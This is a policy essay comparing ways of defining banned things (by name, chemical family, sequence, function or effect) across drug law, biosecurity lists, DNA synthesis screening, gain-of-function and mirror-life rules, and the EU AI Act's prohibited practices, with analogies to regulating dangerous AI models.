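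In 2011, police in Charlottesville, Virginia, began investigating a video shop that sold "bath salts", powders with effects like those of cocaine. Stephen McFadden supplied them for $15 a gram, and the shop charged $30 to $70. According to the Supreme Court's opinion, some of his labels read "not for human consumption", and others said the product did not contain certain listed drugs or their analogues. McFadden argued that he hadn't known the law covered his powders, but a jury convicted him on nine counts.

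The Supreme Court held in 2015 that prosecutors must prove what the seller knew. They can show that he knew the substance was controlled, even if he had no idea what it was. Or they can show that he knew which substance he was selling and the features that made it an analogue, even if he had never heard of the act. The trial judge had not fully explained this to the jury, so the Court sent the case back.

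Chief Justice Roberts thought that knowing a drug's identity should not be enough, because many people who know what a drug is don't know its legal status. He asked readers which of two cough suppressants, dextromethorphan or hydrocodone, is a controlled substance. Some people take both recreationally, but only hydrocodone is controlled. If lawyers have trouble saying which drugs are on a published list, a shopkeeper can hardly be expected to classify an unlisted one.

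Chemists have no agreed measure of substantial similarity either. In its brief supporting McFadden in *McFadden v. United States* (2015), the National Association of Criminal Defense Lawyers argued that appeal courts used several markedly different tests. The Court answered a complaint about vagueness by pointing out that the knowledge requirement narrows the law. This requirement protects a seller who made an honest mistake, but it doesn't help a chemist who wants to obey the law find the boundary. Most laboratory research is legally safe because a scientist who tests a substance on cells doesn't intend anyone to consume it.

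### When a list entry is worth writing

Kaplow's economic analysis of rules and standards helps to explain why the United States uses both a list and a similarity test. If F is the extra cost of writing a rule, s is the saving each time somebody applies it instead of a standard, and n is the number of times, the rule is cheaper when

ns > F.

If evaluating and listing a drug costs $600,000, and the listing saves $30,000 of expert testimony per trial, it pays for itself after 20 trials. Fentanyl leads to thousands of prosecutions, so it is well worth listing, but a powder that one shop sells for a summer may lead to only one prosecution.

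With drugs, n also depends on the rule. Once the DEA names a substance, manufacturers may switch to another, and the agency will have spent $600,000 on a ban that hardly anybody violates. The ban might still be worthwhile if the old drug was more dangerous than its replacement, but nobody can know that in advance.

The formula also leaves out the harm done before a court decides. If a jury finds in 2027 that a powder was an analogue, the verdict comes too late to help people who took it in 2025. This omission matters less if sellers think a conviction is likely, because the standard may then deter them from the start.

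### Banning a family: fentanyl and its relatives

A family definition, like the Novichok entries in the Chemical Weapons Convention, covers many substances at once, which saves the work of writing a rule for each. Britain has used such definitions for decades. The Home Office (2018) counted more than 500 new substances that the Misuse of Drugs Act 1971 already covered, by name or by family.

Fentanyl provides the most evidence about what happens next. By early 2019, China had listed 25 fentanyl-type drugs individually, but its chemical exporters could still make unlisted ones. China brought the whole class under control on 1 May 2019. The DEA had already done so in the United States in February 2018 with an emergency order, which Congress extended repeatedly and made permanent in July 2025 through the HALT Fentanyl Act.

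A 2021 GAO report found that police encounters with the newly covered relatives of fentanyl fell by nearly 90 per cent, from about 7,000 in the two years before the American order (2016 and 2017) to about 800 in the two years after (2018 and 2019). The report had no comparison group, and the DEA had also been listing some common relatives individually, so the drop can't be attributed entirely to the class ban. But it makes sense that the ban would reduce encounters, because manufacturers have little reason to design a new fentanyl variant that will be illegal from the first day.

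American deaths from synthetic opioids still rose, from about 31,000 in 2018 to about 74,000 in 2022. Most of the victims had taken ordinary fentanyl, not the near-copies that the family definition dealt with. American officials reported that direct shipments of fentanyl from China fell after the 2019 ban, but Mexican criminal groups made the drug themselves from imported ingredients.

Another group of synthetic opioids, the nitazenes, then spread. Chemists had developed them as painkillers in the 1950s, and their structure differs enough from fentanyl's that the class bans did not cover them. All seven new opioids that EU members reported in 2024 were nitazenes. Britain's National Crime Agency linked them to 333 deaths that year. China banned nitazenes as a class in July 2025.

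Class bans on fentanyl's relatives probably encouraged some manufacturers to switch to nitazenes, and the timing broadly fits. However, one nitazene was on sale in the EU by April 2019, a month before China's class ban took effect. The Taliban's ban on growing opium poppies, announced in 2022, also gave dealers a reason to look for substitutes for heroin. Nobody can say how many of the deaths would have happened without the class bans.

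A chemical family can also include inactive substances. In 1985, the DEA used its emergency power to schedule two relatives of fentanyl, and the listing lapsed a year later. The Congressional Research Service reports that the agency eventually described both as "essentially inactive". Under a permanent class ban, a scientist who wants to find out whether such a relative is harmless, or useful as an antidote, must first register to handle a Schedule I drug. The HALT Fentanyl Act eased this problem by creating a faster registration route for some research.

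### Banning an effect: the United Kingdom

On 26 May 2016, the UK's Psychoactive Substances Act made it illegal to supply almost any substance that can affect a person's mental functioning or emotional state by stimulating or depressing the central nervous system. That definition fits coffee, so Parliament exempted caffeine, along with alcohol, nicotine, food, medicines and drugs that the older law already controlled. It also exempted approved scientific research. People may possess substances the Act covers for their own use, except in prison.

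Under this definition, a manufacturer gains nothing by altering a molecule if the new version still gets people high. Sellers can usually tell that they are breaking the law, because they are selling the drug for its effect. But a prosecutor has to prove that effect, and it would be unethical to give volunteers an untested drug to prove it, so experts rely on laboratory tests.

The law's scope was also disputed. In 2016, the government's scientific advisers concluded that "poppers", which people inhale for a brief rush, fell outside the definition because they affected the brain only indirectly. Two prosecutions for selling nitrous oxide (laughing gas) collapsed in 2017 after the defence argued that it was an exempt medicine. Later that year, the Court of Appeal ruled that canisters sold for recreation didn't qualify for the exemption.

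The act required the government to review it after 30 months. The Home Office's *Review of the Psychoactive Substances Act 2016* (2018) compared the market before and after the ban. According to a summary by the UN drugs office (UNODC), *Changes in the NPS market since the Psychoactive Substances Act 2016* (2018), the review identified 332 retailers that had stopped selling the drugs, along with 492 arrests by December 2016 and 989 seizures by March 2017. Prices rose and the drugs became harder to get.

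Use also fell. In the national crime survey for England and Wales, the share of adults under 60 who had taken a new psychoactive substance in the past year dropped from 0.7 per cent in 2015–16 to 0.4 per cent in 2016–17. But the share was already falling before the act took effect, from 0.9 per cent in 2014–15, and the survey doesn't cover prisoners or people sleeping rough. According to Root (2018), in *Psychoactive drug use falls*, the review found high use of synthetic cannabinoids in both groups and warned that the act might have had little effect in prisons.

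Street dealers took over much of the trade from the shops. They charged more for stronger products, according to The Pharmaceutical Journal's *Sales of ‘legal highs’ move to streets following head shop closures*, and new substances continued to appear. The act's wording left almost no loopholes, and shops with a visible address obeyed it, but dealers who were already selling heroin had no reason to.

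### Permission that nobody obtained: New Zealand

New Zealand tried conditional permission with its Psychoactive Substances Act of July 2013, which allowed companies to sell a new recreational drug if they proved it posed no more than a low risk of harm. Until the full system was ready, products already on the market could stay on sale with interim approval, and about 40 did. The number of shops selling them fell from several thousand to about 150.

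Residents complained about the remaining shops, and doctors continued to see patients harmed by the products. In May 2014, Parliament cancelled every interim approval. After protests about animal testing, it also barred the regulator from using animal tests as evidence that a product was safe. Researchers normally have to test a drug on animals before they can try it on people, so companies had no practical way to prove low risk. Five years after the act took effect, the regulator had not fully approved any products.

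New Zealand's licensing system therefore worked as a ban. No legal low-risk drug ever reached the shops, so the country's experience doesn't settle whether such drugs would have drawn people away from dangerous ones. It does suggest that before a legislature passes a licensing law for AI models, it should ask what evidence the developer of a safe model could actually submit, because if there is none, the law will also work as a ban.

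### How cannabis is leaving the strictest tier

Congress placed cannabis in Schedule I in 1970. For decades, the DEA would not recognise an accepted medical use without well-controlled clinical trials, which were hard to run partly because cannabis was in Schedule I. Meanwhile, nearly all the states legalised some medical use. In 2023, the health department applied a different test, which gave weight to doctors' widespread experience under those state laws, and recommended moving cannabis to Schedule III. The Justice Department proposed the change in May 2024, but the hearings planned for January 2025 never took place.

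On 23 April 2026, the Department of Justice moved cannabis products approved by the Food and Drug Administration, and cannabis held under a state medical licence, out of Schedule I with immediate effect, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Department of Justice Eases Control of Medical Marijuana* (2026). The department relied on its power to carry out drug treaties, which let it skip the usual procedure and findings. Unlicensed cannabis stayed in Schedule I. The same plant can now be in or out of Schedule I depending on who holds it, so the order works much like a licence. In May, Nebraska, Indiana and Louisiana asked a federal court to review the order (*Petition for Review*, 2026).

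The proposal to move all cannabis to Schedule III was still undecided in late 2026. A DEA judge held hearings over the summer, and the DEA admitted only opponents of the change as outside participants. In September, the judge paused the case because of a GAO report about gaps in the government's written scheduling procedures. NORML, which campaigns for legalisation, reported in *Judge Denies Opponents' Request To Reopen Rescheduling Hearing* (2026) that the judge later admitted the GAO report as evidence but refused to reopen the hearing. By 6 November, the parties had filed their final briefs and were waiting for the judge's recommendation (Angell, *DEA And Marijuana Rescheduling Opponents File Final Briefs In Hearing*, 2026). Recreational use would remain a federal crime even in Schedule III.

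Congress never defined "currently accepted medical use" and didn't amend the phrase during the dispute over cannabis. Cannabis began to move toward a less restrictive schedule when officials changed how they tested for accepted medical use. A legislature that expects to relax a ban one day could avoid such a dispute by writing into the law what evidence would justify relaxing it and ensuring that researchers can legally collect that evidence.

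### An invented drug and a copied model

Suppose a chemist invents a stimulant called Lumo. It is related to a listed drug and has a similar effect, but its structure falls just outside every family definition. A shop wants to sell it, and a university wants to study its effect on brain cells as a first step towards a treatment for narcolepsy.

| Definition | Can the shop sell it? | What must a prosecutor prove? | Can the university study it? |
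|---|---|---|---|
| Name | Yes, until the DEA lists it | After listing, that the powder is Lumo and that the seller knew this or knew it was controlled | Yes, but after listing it must register |
| Family | Yes, because Lumo falls just outside | For a drug inside the family, that the structure fits and that the seller had the required knowledge | Yes, though work on a relative inside the family requires registration |
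| Similarity (US) | Probably not, but only a jury can say | Similar structure and effect, intended human consumption and the seller's knowledge | Yes, because nobody will consume it |
| Effect (UK) | No | That it can affect the mind, and that the seller at least should have suspected so | Yes, if the research is approved |

If the chemist had given Lumo an entirely new structure, as with the nitazenes, the similarity test probably would not have covered it either, leaving only the effect definition to do so.

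Suppose a legislature has banned the flaw-finding model, and somebody *fine-tunes* a stolen copy (trains it a little further on new data). A ban by name would have to identify the model, most simply by a digital fingerprint calculated from its file. Changing a single weight changes the fingerprint, so the new copy would be legal. Anyone can make such a change in seconds, whereas a chemist may need months to develop a new drug.

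A family definition could cover every model derived from the banned one's weights. Fine-tuning usually changes the weights only slightly, so an examiner who has both files can often recognise the relationship. This definition would also catch a copy retrained until it could no longer attack anything, much as the DEA's 1985 listing caught two inactive drugs. It would miss a new model trained on the banned model's answers, unless the legislature added such models. It would also miss an equally dangerous model that another company built independently.

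A similarity test would probably work worse for models than for drugs. Many language models share almost the same architecture, so by that measure the flaw-finding model is "substantially similar" to a harmless homework tutor. Experts could compare training data or test scores instead, but they would agree even less than the chemists do about what counts as similar.

An effect definition for AI would ban a capability, such as being able to break into a specified kind of network. It would cover fine-tuned copies of a banned model, models trained on its answers, and independently developed models with the same capability. Proving that a model has the capability would be easier in one respect than proving a drug's effect, because testers can run the model against a practice network without endangering anybody. Exemptions would be harder to write. Parliament could exempt coffee because caffeine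 is mild, but a legislature could not safely exempt general-purpose models, since some of them may be better at breaking into networks than any specialised tool.

A legislature could combine two of these definitions. A family definition would give police and hosting companies a fairly clear rule about copies of models already known to be dangerous. A capability test, applied before release, would cover unlisted models. Both would need an exemption for approved testers, because otherwise nobody could legally run a suspect model to show that it had been listed by mistake.

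## Listing dangers by name, sequence or function: biosecurity lists

A list of dangerous germs has to cover things that keep changing. Unlike nerve agents, bacteria and viruses reproduce and mutate by themselves. Scientists can also alter them on purpose. Governments have tried to identify dangerous germs by name, by genetic sequence and by what they can do.

### The US Select Agent list

In 1995, an Ohio man with ties to a white supremacist group ordered plague bacteria by mail from a supplier in Maryland. Owning them was legal, so prosecutors charged him with fraud over how he ordered them. Congress began regulating transfers of dangerous germs the next year. After somebody mailed anthrax to politicians and journalists in 2001, killing five people, Congress regulated possession too.

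The resulting Select Agent list names about 60 bacteria, viruses, toxins and other agents that could severely harm people, animals or plants. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) runs the programme with the Agriculture Department's Animal and Plant Health Inspection Service (APHIS). For human diseases, the U.S. Code's *Enhanced control of dangerous biological agents and toxins* requires the health secretary to consider how exposure affects people, how contagious the agent is and how it spreads, whether effective drugs and vaccines exist, and any other relevant criteria, including the needs of children. As with the DEA's eight factors for drugs, the law doesn't assign weights to these criteria. Measles spreads much more easily than Ebola, but only Ebola is on the list, presumably in part because measles has had a good vaccine for decades.

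A laboratory may still work with a listed agent after registering, under duties that resemble those of a strict licence. The FBI checks everyone who will have access, the laboratory writes security and safety plans, and inspectors visit. The laboratory also needs approval before sending the agent elsewhere, and it must report any theft, loss or release. The Federal Select Agent Program counted 230 registered organisations in its report for 2024, of which 36 per cent were academic. Just over half had registered for "Tier 1" agents, which need the tightest security.

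Small amounts of a toxin are exempt. A lead researcher may hold up to 1 milligram of botulinum toxin or 1,000 milligrams of ricin without registering. The Federal Select Agent Program raised the limit for one group of snail toxins from 100 to 200 milligrams in January 2025, according to its *2024 SA Grams* (2024). Bacteria and viruses have no such exemption, because a tiny sample can grow into a large one.

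The law requires officials to review the list every two years, as APHIS's *Agricultural Bioterrorism Protection Act of 2002* (2024) explains, but changing it takes longer. The most recent large revision began with a public notice in 2020. Officials proposed specific changes in January 2024, according to the Federal Register (2024), and published the final rules that December.

The revision removed five agents, including three species of *Brucella*, bacteria that infect livestock and sometimes people (Federal Select Agent Program's *Changes to the Select Agent and Toxin List*). According to APHIS, the reviewers had considered whether listing an agent would seriously hold back research on treating or preventing the disease. It makes sense to include this question in any periodic review, because a list that officials only add to will eventually obstruct research on remedies.

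### Export lists and a treaty with no list

The Select Agent rules cover possession by laboratories in the United States, while the Australia Group, an informal arrangement of 42 countries and the European Union, covers exports. Its members agree on common lists of germs, toxins and equipment, such as large fermenters, and each requires exporters to get a licence for them. If one member refuses an export, the others agree not to approve essentially the same sale without consulting it first. Members also control unlisted items if the exporter knows, or the government warns, that the buyer may want them for a weapon.

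The group's lists also cover certain genes from listed organisms, and genetically modified organisms that contain those genes. So a company can't avoid the licence by moving a dangerous gene from a listed bacterium into an unlisted one.

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 does not list specific germs or toxins. Its members promise never to develop, produce, stockpile or acquire any "of types and in quantities that have no justification" for peaceful purposes. This works like the general-purpose criterion for chemicals, so the treaty has covered every new organism since it took effect in 1975. But nobody can inspect a member's laboratories to check compliance. The Soviet Union helped to write the treaty and then secretly built the largest biological weapons programme in history.

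Richard Guthrie, who has reported on meetings of the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) for two decades, acknowledges in *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (CBW Events, 2026) that the treaty lacks formal verification but credits it with helping to keep biological weapons rare. Negotiations on a binding inspection protocol collapsed in 2001. Since 2022, a working group has been discussing verification again, as well as a proposed permanent panel of scientific advisers. In one of the hardest disputes, over export controls, exporting countries want to decide for themselves what to sell, while importing countries want protection against refusals.

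By the end of August 2026, delegates had agreed, at least informally, on 93.5 per cent of the working group's draft report, according to CBW Events' *The final day of the penultimate session and some reflections* (2026). They had five working days left, from 7 to 11 December. The group works by consensus, as the talks on autonomous weapons do.

### Where names fail

Farmers protect cattle from anthrax with a vaccine made from a weakened strain of the anthrax bacterium. This strain belongs to the same species as the one in the 2001 anthrax letters, so a list that went by species alone would require a vaccine maker to register. The Select Agent programme therefore also keeps a list of weakened strains that it exempts.

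Exempting strains by name can also go wrong. In 2009, a University of Chicago researcher died after working with a weakened strain of plague that was on the exempt list. The researcher had an undiagnosed inherited condition that probably made the infection deadly. The strain was much less dangerous to nearly everyone, but "harmless" described only its effect on typical people.

A more serious problem is that an organism can be altered to become more dangerous and still keep its name. In 2001, Australian scientists trying to make mice infertile reported that they had accidentally created a mousepox virus that killed even vaccinated mice. Mousepox doesn't infect people and wasn't a select agent. The new virus was still called mousepox, although it was far more dangerous to mice. The CDC faced a similar problem with coronaviruses, and in November 2021 it listed certain laboratory-made hybrids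 of the 2003 SARS virus and the Covid virus. It did not list the Covid virus itself, which had already spread worldwide.

### Listing by genetic sequence

An organism's genome is much more specific than its name, so US officials asked the National Academies whether they could define select agents by sequence. A committee of the National Research Council answered in 2010 in *Sequence-Based Classification of Select Agents*.

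The committee separated two tasks. The first was *prediction*, which meant reading an unfamiliar genome and working out whether the organism would be dangerous enough to list. The committee concluded that nobody could do this or would be able to in the near future. How dangerous an organism is depends on many genes acting together and on the animal it infects. Some of the legal criteria, such as whether a vaccine exists, can't be read from the genome.

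The second task was *classification*, comparing a new sequence with known ones to decide whether it belongs with a listed agent. The committee thought this was possible. Laboratories could then tell more easily whether an altered or partly synthetic organism still counted as the listed one. The committee also described a "yellow flag" system for sequences that deserved attention but not full regulation. Both systems would need experts to maintain a database indefinitely, and neither would detect a danger unlike anything already listed.

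Prediction has improved a great deal since then. AI systems can now predict the shapes of most natural proteins from their sequences, and models trained on genomes can write new genomes. In August 2026, a team from Stanford University and the Arc Institute reported in *Science* that it had designed working viruses with two such models. Axios' *Now AI can create new viruses* (2026) called them the first AI-made organisms never seen in nature. The viruses infect only *E. coli* bacteria, and the team hopes similar ones could treat infections that resist antibiotics. According to Scientific American, the models were trained on the genomes of more than two million viruses that infect bacteria, but not on those of viruses that infect plants or animals.

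A list of names has no entry for a newly designed virus. Classification by sequence would probably still have worked, because Scientific American reported that the new viruses are more than 90 per cent similar to known ones, but it would become less reliable as designs moved further from their natural relatives. The experiment also supports some of the committee's caution about prediction. In a preliminary version of the study, released in 2025, only 16 of about 300 designs produced working viruses, and the researchers needed laboratory tests to find out which ones. Predicting how severely a new virus would affect people is much harder than predicting whether it can infect one kind of bacterium.

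The chair of the working group opened the treaty talks that August by citing the new viruses as a sign that capabilities might grow faster than governments' ability to prevent misuse. As with newly invented poisons, the ban already covers such a virus if someone makes it as a weapon, but breaches are hard to detect.

### Checking orders for DNA

Companies sell made-to-order DNA to laboratories, which gives governments a chance to check orders before an organism exists. *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) traces screening to 2002, when scientists made poliovirus from chemicals. By the mid-2000s, private organisations had developed screening software that companies could use voluntarily.

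To screen an order, the company compares the DNA sequence with a database of *sequences of concern*, which are stretches of DNA linked to dangerous organisms or toxins. It also checks who the customer is and whether they have a legitimate reason to order. A match doesn't necessarily stop the sale, since a vaccine laboratory may have a good reason to order part of a dangerous virus. Like the Chemical Weapons Convention, screening combines a list with a judgment about purpose.

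The US government's first screening guidance, in 2010, concentrated on sequences unique to listed organisms. This approach could flag harmless genes and miss harmful ones from unlisted organisms. In 2023, the health department recommended that companies also look for sequences known to contribute to toxicity or disease, whatever organism they come from. Under this guidance, sellers should also verify each recipient of a sequence of concern and keep records of transfers, according to the *synthetic nucleic acid screening* page of ASPR, the department's preparedness office. In 2025, researchers led by Bruce Wittmann at Microsoft showed that screening could miss some AI-designed proteins, according to the University of Nebraska Medical Center.

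To list sequences by function, somebody has to decide what each one does, and scientists don't know this for many genes. Two companies could follow the same guidance with different databases and reach different answers. The latest US national screening policy, which the White House issued on 5 November 2026, addresses this by having one agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), maintain the list of sequences of concern and the method for identifying them. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* explains that NIST will also verify the screening services and test them for weaknesses, whereas suppliers previously vouched for themselves.

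Anyone who receives federal money for life sciences research will have to buy synthetic DNA and RNA from approved suppliers. The suppliers must screen every order of at least 50 nucleotides (the units of DNA), verify customers and report flagged orders. The rules also cover benchtop machines that print DNA inside a laboratory, which must not run any job that a verified service hasn't authorised. The CITI Program's *National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* adds that suppliers must keep their records for at least eight years. The policy takes full effect in October 2027.

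The United States still has no general law that requires DNA companies to screen. The policy applies to people who take federal research money, and a buyer who breaks it can lose that money for up to five years. NTI notes that it doesn't cover privately funded laboratories, companies or individuals. A later president could also revise it. Bills in both chambers of Congress would close some of these gaps, and the industry largely supports legislation because companies that screen compete with companies that don't. In June 2026, the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI joined leaders of DNA companies in signing an open letter for mandatory screening (FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026)).

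The European Commission has included screening in a proposed biotechnology law, according to ARI (2026), a group that campaigns for AI safeguards. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, notes similar efforts in Britain and New Zealand, and suggests that American rules could spread without a treaty because foreign suppliers want American customers. Hopkins also recommends building on NIST's tests of what a screening service can detect. With such tests, the government could require a given level of detection and leave companies free to improve their methods.

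### From listed germs to listed outcomes

Rules on research have moved away from names faster than any of these lists has. In 2011, two teams reported that they had altered bird flu so that it spread between ferrets through the air. Bird flu was already a select agent, so the laboratories had to keep it secure, but the Select Agent rules barely addressed whether anyone should do the experiment. In 2012, the US government adopted a policy that required extra oversight only for federally funded projects that involved both one of 15 named agents and one of seven kinds of experiment, such as making a germ spread more easily.

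In 2014, the US government paused funding for some work on influenza and two coronaviruses. In 2017, it replaced the pause with a review of experiments on enhanced "potential pandemic pathogens", which it defined by how easily they were likely to spread among people and how severe the disease was likely to be. A 2024 policy combined listing agents by name with defining them by their properties. It had a longer list of agents, nine kinds of experiment and a separate category for pathogens with pandemic potential.

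The 2024 policy was due to take effect on 6 May 2025. The day before, President Trump signed Executive Order 14292, which suspended federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function" research. *Gain-of-function* research gives an organism new or stronger properties. The order also required a replacement policy within 120 days, but the replacement came out on 28 July 2026, almost eleven months late.

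The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) describes itself as a shift from a "list-based approach to a risk-based approach". It applies to any microorganism, infectious material or biological toxin that can cause harm, including harm to crops, water or equipment. It bars federal funding for research that "could result in significant negative societal consequences" and that seeks, achieves or carries a substantial risk of one of seven outcomes, such as making the agent more transmissible, helping it resist treatment or recreating an extinct germ.

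If a project only might produce such an outcome, a single national board must review it before an agency can fund it. The researcher first decides whether the project qualifies and signs a statement recording that decision. If the project might qualify, the researcher also helps write an assessment of its risks and benefits. The board may audit up to a quarter of the statements in which researchers declare that a project doesn't qualify.

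The policy states that such research should not happen "in any circumstance", but a footnote adds that medical benefits "should be weighed" against the harm. As in the Chemical Weapons Convention, much of the exception is in the definition of what is banned.

The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research, is moving its general safety rules in the same direction. Its current guidelines, which date from the 1970s, cover a technique, combining DNA from different sources. NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026) proposes a policy covering all biohazards, however scientists made them.

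### Which version could researchers apply?

Suppose a laboratory wants to know whether tuberculosis bacteria are likely to become resistant to a promising new antibiotic. Tuberculosis spreads slowly and doctors can usually cure it, but resistant forms kill many people.

| Policy | What triggers oversight | The tuberculosis project |
|---|---|---|
| 2012 | One of 15 named agents and one of seven kinds of experiment | Outside, because tuberculosis isn't one of the 15 |
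| 2017 | Enhancing a pathogen likely to spread widely and cause severe disease | Probably outside, but the laboratory must judge how the germ would spread |
| 2026 | Any harmful agent, one of seven outcomes and serious consequences for society | Unclear, because resistance is a listed outcome and the consequences are a matter of opinion |

Researchers could apply the 2012 policy most consistently, at least in deciding which germs it covered, though they might still disagree about whether an experiment was of a listed kind. Its weakness was that an experiment on an unlisted germ could be just as dangerous and need no extra review. The 2026 policy closes that gap but relies on each laboratory to predict both what an experiment will produce and how badly society would suffer. An outcome counts as a potential one if experts would expect it with "a non-trivial likelihood", which could mean one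 chance in ten to one biologist and one in a thousand to another.

Even some scientists who favour strict rules complained about the policy's wording (SEJ, *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews*, 2026). The epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch, who has long called for tighter oversight of this research, said the policy could prove too loose or too strict in practice (Huxiu, *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议*, 2026). The immunologist Gigi Gronvall thought it was meant to frighten scientists away from all research on infectious disease. The American Society for Microbiology warned that it would weaken the country's response to outbreaks (CIDRAP, *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*).

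These worries seem reasonable given the projects the government had already stopped. According to Huxiu, forty projects suspended in 2025 remained on hold after the new policy came out, and about half concerned tuberculosis. Some of the suspended work was on antibodies and was not directly related to making a germ more dangerous.

The penalties will also probably lead cautious universities to report too much. A researcher who wrongly says that a project is outside the policy can lose federal funding for up to five years, while one who wrongly says it might be inside loses only time. Cobb (2026), in *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research*, describes the new test as centred on consequences, which are what a laboratory knows least about.

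The single review board could make the policy more consistent over time. If it published its reasons, researchers could compare their projects with earlier decisions, as lawyers do with court cases. The policy requires the board to report its recommendations publicly every year, but not to give detailed reasons. Funding agencies also had to issue guidance within 120 days, and specific examples in that guidance would help more than another definition. A legislature writing a capability test for AI models would likewise have to choose between letting every developer interpret the words and having one body decide the hard cases in public.

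The policy places few restrictions on AI. Purely computational research, including the design of new organisms on a computer, remains eligible for funding unless it involves certain foreign countries or institutions. The restrictions begin when a project plans to make the organism. An interagency group will monitor the use of AI in biology, according to Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026). The policy therefore draws the line at a physical act that inspectors can recognise, and leaves separate tests to measure how much AI models help would-be attackers.

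### Mirror life: a ban on something nobody has made

Many of the molecules in living things come in left-handed and right-handed forms that are mirror images. Life on Earth builds its proteins from left-handed parts and its DNA from right-handed ones. A *mirror organism* would reverse them all. Nobody has made one, and in 2024 the leading researchers thought one was at least a decade away.

In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in *Science* against creating mirror bacteria. Their article, *Confronting Risks of Mirror Life* (Adamala and colleagues, 2024), argued that these bacteria might escape the immune systems of people, animals and plants, which recognise germs partly by the shapes of their molecules. Natural predators of bacteria might not be able to attack them either, so they could spread with little to stop them. Some of the scientists had hoped to build mirror cells. The group asked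 funders not to support creating mirror life unless compelling evidence showed that it would be safe, which puts the burden of proof on anyone who wants to make it.

The case for a ban on making mirror cells is unusually strong by the tests applied to other technologies. The worst outcome would be irreversible, few laboratories could attempt the work, and no industry depends on it. Mirror-image molecules may make useful drugs because the body breaks them down slowly, but chemists can make them without a living mirror cell, and the authors did not want to restrict that work.

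The definition is also clear, because chemists can measure handedness. Nobody has to predict how dangerous a particular mirror organism would be. The definition covers every mirror species at once and, unlike the definitions of some drug families, includes nothing that people already use.

The objections are mostly about evidence and timing. The danger is a prediction from theory, and scientists can't test it fully without making the mirror bacteria they want to ban. Some doubt that the bacteria would find enough food in nature. Others worry that a ban on a distant possibility would discourage useful chemistry. Ting Zhu, a biologist in China who works on mirror-image molecules, argued in *Nature* in 2025 that people should not confuse research on these molecules with the creation of mirror organisms.

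That distinction gets harder to keep as the chemistry advances. Scientists who met in 2025 to discuss the warning disagreed about whether a prohibition should begin at the finished organism or earlier, at components that would make one feasible. A rule against finished organisms is clear and would block almost no useful work, but it might apply only once the last step had become easy. Prohibiting components would leave a wider margin of safety but rule out some work that could lead to medicines.

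A UNESCO bioethics committee recommended a global moratorium on mirror life in 2025. By September 2026, no government had passed a law against it, according to Huxiu, and scientists remained divided over whether a ban was premature. But the July 2026 US policy bars federal funding for creating mirror organisms, in a footnote to the first of its seven outcomes, "enhancing the harmful consequences of the biological agent".

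Mirror organisms fit awkwardly in this policy. It defines a biological agent as something capable of causing harm, and scientists disagree about whether a mirror organism could. A mirror bacterium also wouldn't be an enhanced version of any existing germ. A separate entry that defined mirror organisms by their chemistry would avoid both problems, and could state whether the rule covers any of the steps that come before making a living cell. A private laboratory could still do the work legally, because the policy restricts only government-funded work.

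## Writing elements and exceptions: the EU AI Act's prohibited practices

Unlike the American research policy, the European Union's AI Act binds private companies directly, including foreign ones that sell AI systems in the EU. It classifies the risk of AI systems as unacceptable, high, limited or minimal (Pingen, 2025, *Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices*).

Article 5 bans the practices at the highest risk level. High-risk systems, such as software that ranks job applicants, are legal if their makers and users meet many conditions, including risk management, human oversight and record-keeping. Chatbots and deepfakes need labels, and the Act sets no requirements for most other software.

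Article 5 took effect on 2 February 2025. Two days later, the European Commission published its *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices established by Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2025), which interpret each ban and give examples. The guidelines are not binding, and *Prohibited practices*, a page from the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, adds that every case needs its own assessment.

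### Ten practices and their elements

Lawyers call the facts that a prosecutor must prove the *elements* of an offence. Theft, for example, requires taking something that belongs to somebody else and intending to keep it. A guest who takes the wrong umbrella by mistake hasn't stolen it, because one element is missing. Similarly, each ban in Article 5 applies only when all its elements are present. The original law had eight bans, and legislators added the last two in the table in 2026.

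| Practice | What an authority must also show |
|---|---|
| Manipulation | A subliminal, manipulative or deceptive technique that distorts people's decisions, with significant harm done or reasonably likely |
| Exploiting vulnerability | A weakness due to age, disability or social or economic situation, distorted behaviour, and significant harm done or reasonably likely |
| Social scoring | Bad treatment in an unrelated context, or out of proportion to what the person did |
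| Predicting crime | A prediction about an individual based solely on profiling or personality |
| Building face databases | Untargeted scraping of images from the internet or security cameras |
| Emotion recognition | Use at work or in education, without a medical or safety reason |
| Biometric categorisation | Inferring a person's race, politics, union membership, beliefs, sex life or sexual orientation from their body |
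| Live biometric identification | Use by police, in a publicly accessible place, outside three exceptions |
| Sexual images without consent | A realistic depiction of an identifiable person who did not explicitly consent |
| Child sexual abuse material | Material that fits the EU's existing definition, with no legal defence |

Almost every prohibited practice combines a technology with a particular use of it. Software that profiles people is legal, for example, and police may use it alongside evidence of a crime. The ban applies only if they rely on the profile alone. These are conditional bans, to use the term applied to other technologies.

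DLA Piper (2025) notes that the Act's general exclusions also apply to the prohibited practices, so Article 5 does not cover a system that a government uses exclusively for national security.

### Emotion recognition at work, at school and elsewhere

Some companies sell software they claim can read people's emotions from their faces or voices. The Commission's 2021 proposal for the Act would not have banned its use in workplaces, as Wolters Kluwer's *The Prohibition of AI Emotion Recognition Technologies in the Workplace* points out. Legislators added the ban during negotiations. The Act's preamble gives two reasons for it: the science is weak, since people express emotions differently across cultures and situations, and employees and students are in a poor position to refuse.

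Under the EU AI Act, the same software can be prohibited or permitted depending on whose voice it analyses. A call centre that uses software to detect anger in its employees' voices breaks Article 5. The guidelines treat the software as legal if it analyses only customers' voices, to help employees deal with angry callers, but it then counts as a high-risk system and must meet the conditions for one.

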